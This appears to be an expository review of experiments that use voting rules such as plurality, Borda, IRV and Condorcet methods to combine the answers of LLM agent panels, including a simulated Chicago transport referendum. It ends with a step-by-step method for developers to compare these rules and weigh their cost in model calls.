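In the 2024 trial by Zhao and colleagues, ten agents running on the same model ranked the options in each question. A program then counted the same ballots under several rules, including the Condorcet rules Minimax and Ranked Pairs. The researchers repeated this with eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama and Qwen, all now out of date. The questions came from MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro with up to ten options per question, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

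These are some of the results, as percentages of right answers averaged over five runs:

| Model and test | One agent's ballot, picked at random | Plurality | Borda | Minimax | Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | 75.6 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4, MMLU-Pro | 46.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU-Pro | 25.9 | 26.5 | 28.5 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU-Pro | 21.3 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 23.0 | 23.4 |
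| GLM-4 9B, MMLU-Pro | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 36.2 |

Across the 24 combinations of model and test, Minimax scored higher than plurality in eight, lower in eight and the same in eight. Ranked Pairs scored higher in seven, lower in eight and the same in nine. Chance would produce about these results if the three rules were equally good. Neither rule's score was ever more than 1.2 points from plurality's.

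The best hint of a benefit comes from MMLU-Pro, whose questions have more answer options, so votes can split more ways. Ranked Pairs beat plurality there for five of the eight models and lost for one, with an average gain of about 0.4 points. This gain is too small and uneven to count as a finding, but it suggests that a benefit may be more likely on questions with many options.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the ten agents with ones that voted at random. Most rules kept their accuracy until about four agents were random, and plurality compared well with the more complicated rules. Rankings were more useful for making shortlists. Borda and Ranked Pairs kept the right answer among the top few options more often than plurality did, which would help a panel that passes two or three options to a person.

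In 2026, a different team (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues) tested the same rules on the same three sets of questions in *AgentCDM*, with five responses per question from each of five models. A single agent averaged 65.9%. Plurality, Borda, IRV, Minimax and Ranked Pairs all came within about 0.2 points of that, so neither voting nor ranking made a noticeable difference. A model the team had trained to weigh the agents' answers against the evidence reached 77.5%.

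The two trials had different results on whether voting helps, perhaps partly because they used different baselines. GPT-4's gain of nearly seven points in the 2024 trial was over a ranking drawn at random from the panel, and a well-prompted single agent might have been harder to beat. In *AgentCDM*, GPT-4 working alone scored 84.7% on MMLU, more than any GPT-4 panel in the 2024 trial. That comparison is imperfect because the prompts and settings differed, and perhaps the version of GPT-4 did too.

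In both trials, all the agents in each voting panel ran on the same model. *AgentCDM* also mixed answers from five models, but only to test its trained decision-maker. The trials therefore provide little evidence about panels that mix models, and none about agents whose owners want different outcomes.

### Trials with other ranked rules

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of voting with three kinds of consensus on six sets of questions, using three runs of each. Three Llama 3 agents, playing different experts, discussed each question before deciding. The study did not test a Condorcet rule. Its ranked vote adds up positions, so it is a form of Borda.

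Kaesberg's thesis on decision protocols went online in July 2026 but dates from December 2024. It reports the same figures for the smaller Llama model, so the two publications describe one trial. The thesis adds a set of mathematics problems and more results for the larger model:

| Test | Small model, simple vote | Small model, ranked vote | Large model, simple vote | Large model, ranked vote | Large model alone |
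|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.3 | 49.2 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.0 | 33.1 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 30.5 | 27.3 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.2 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (several-step reasoning) | 58.5 | 56.2 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 78.2 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 55.2 | 52.5 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| Mathematics | 9.5 | 6.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 26.7 |

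A simple vote here means a plurality vote, with another round of discussion after a tie. The last column shows the large model's results when it reasons step by step without a panel.

Ranked voting beat simple voting on two of the seven tests with each model. With the small model, the gain from ranking on SQuAD 2.0 was larger than the variation between runs, but so were the losses on MMLU and MuSR. With three runs per test, these results are no evidence that ranking is better. The single large model matched or beat both kinds of vote on five tests and more than doubled their score in mathematics.

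Kaesberg and colleagues report that voting beat consensus by 13.2% on reasoning tasks but trailed it by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. Much of the reasoning gap comes from MuSR, where the small model often failed to follow the instructions under consensus. With the large model, consensus scored slightly higher than voting on MuSR, but voting kept its advantage on SQuAD 2.0.

Under approval voting, agents approved so many answers that 59% of votes with the small model ended without a decision. A designer can avoid this by fixing the number of approvals or using a tie-break.

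Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, report more encouraging results for rankings. They asked one model the same question eight times, had it rank the possible answers each time, and combined the rankings with IRV, Borda or a rule that gives an answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. None of these is a Condorcet rule. These are the average scores for three small models on six sets of questions:

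| Model | Majority vote on single answers | IRV | Borda | Reciprocal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.7 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 54.3 |

The gains are too consistent to dismiss as chance, but we can't attribute them to the counting method. The majority-vote baseline used a different prompt, which asked for one answer instead of a ranking. Having to compare every option may have improved the models' first choices. On questions about dates, Qwen scored 48.0% with single answers and between 58.8% and 60.7% with the ranked rules. The differences between the ranked rules were small compared with their gain over the baseline, which suggests that much of the gain came from the prompt. Counting only the first places on the ranked ballots would show how much.

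Comparing answers seems to help when the right one is in a minority. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) describes a test with 81,390 pools of eight answers. Majority voting was right 63.8% of the time, while the answer that a judging model ranked first was right 69.0% of the time. The judge did better by 7.9 percentage points when between an eighth and five eighths of a model's answers to a question were right. When more than five eighths were right, majority voting did better by 3.2 points.

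Although this ranking came from one model rather than a vote, it suggests a promising design for a panel. Each agent would first answer alone, then privately rank a shuffled, unlabelled list of all the answers. The rankings would give a Condorcet rule new judgments to count, rather than just restating the first answers.

### A simulated referendum in Chicago

When agents represent people who want different things, there is no correct answer to check their decision against. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, simulated a referendum on public transport with 77 GPT-4o agents, one for each of Chicago's community areas. The 27 policy options covered every combination of three bus fares, three sales tax rates and three charges for drivers. Each agent received estimates of travel times and costs, and considered its community's income, spending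 and access to daily destinations before voting.

The researchers compared three ballots, on which agents ranked up to five policies, approved exactly five, or approved as many as they liked. The researchers counted the rankings by instant-runoff voting (IRV), not by a Condorcet rule. The same policy won all three votes, which combined a fare of $0.75, a sales tax of 1% and a charge of $0.50 per car trip.

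We can learn little about the rules from this agreement, because the agents hardly disagreed. The same policy won all ten repetitions of the ranked vote. The average fare, tax and charge among first choices, and how little they varied, imply that nearly nine in ten agents ranked the winner first. Plurality and every Condorcet rule would therefore have elected it too.

Changing the model mattered more. When Claude 3.5 replaced GPT-4o, the original winner won four of ten ranked votes, and a policy with the same fare and driver charge but half the sales tax won the other six. Claude's first choices were also much more varied, so its ballots would be a better test of the voting rules. GPT-4o's choices also changed somewhat when Yan and colleagues added local data to the prompt.

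The simulation can't show that Chicago's residents want either policy, since none of them voted. It also doesn't test competing interests in the stricter sense, because one model cast all the ballots in each vote and no owner stood to gain from a false ballot.

### How to compare rules on one's own task

The cheapest way to compare voting rules is to collect one set of rankings and count it several times. For questions with known answers, a developer could proceed as follows:

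1. Divide the questions into two sets. Use the first to improve the prompts and choose the best single agent, and keep the second for the final comparison.
2. Choose the rules and the tie-break before looking at the results. If random tie-breaks are common, repeat them and average the scores.
3. Ask each agent privately for a ranking, with the options in a random order, and save every ballot.
4. Count the same ballots by plurality, Borda, IRV and at least one Condorcet rule.
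5. Ask the best single agent the same questions in its normal format, without requiring a ranking. This shows whether the panel is worth having at all.
6. Record how often all the agents are wrong, how often one option has more than half of the first places, and how often the right answer is the Condorcet winner but loses under plurality. The last figure shows how many answers a Condorcet rule could rescue.

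Two voting rules usually choose the same option on most questions, so a difference in their overall accuracy may come from only a few questions. Suppose Minimax and plurality choose different options on 30 of 1,000 questions. Minimax is right on 18 of these, plurality on nine, and neither on three. Minimax's overall accuracy is then 0.9 percentage points higher, but if the rules were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to nine would occur about 12% of the time. To tell which rule is better, the developer would need more questions, preferably ones on which the agents disagree.

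When the agents' preferences conflict, the developer can still count the same ballots under several voting rules, but needs measures other than accuracy. Useful ones are how often the rules elect different options, how often there is a Condorcet winner, and how many agents prefer another option to the one elected. If the agents have different owners, the test should also include agents instructed to get the best result for their owner.

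The final comparison is the number of model calls. On 1,000 questions, nine agents that each submit a full ranking need 9,000 calls, while a single agent needs 1,000. If the panel gets 850 right and the best single agent gets 830, each extra right answer takes 400 additional calls. Asking each agent about every pair of four options in both orders would raise the panel's total to 108,000 calls. Developers should also test nine attempts per question by the best single agent, which take as many calls as nine rankings.
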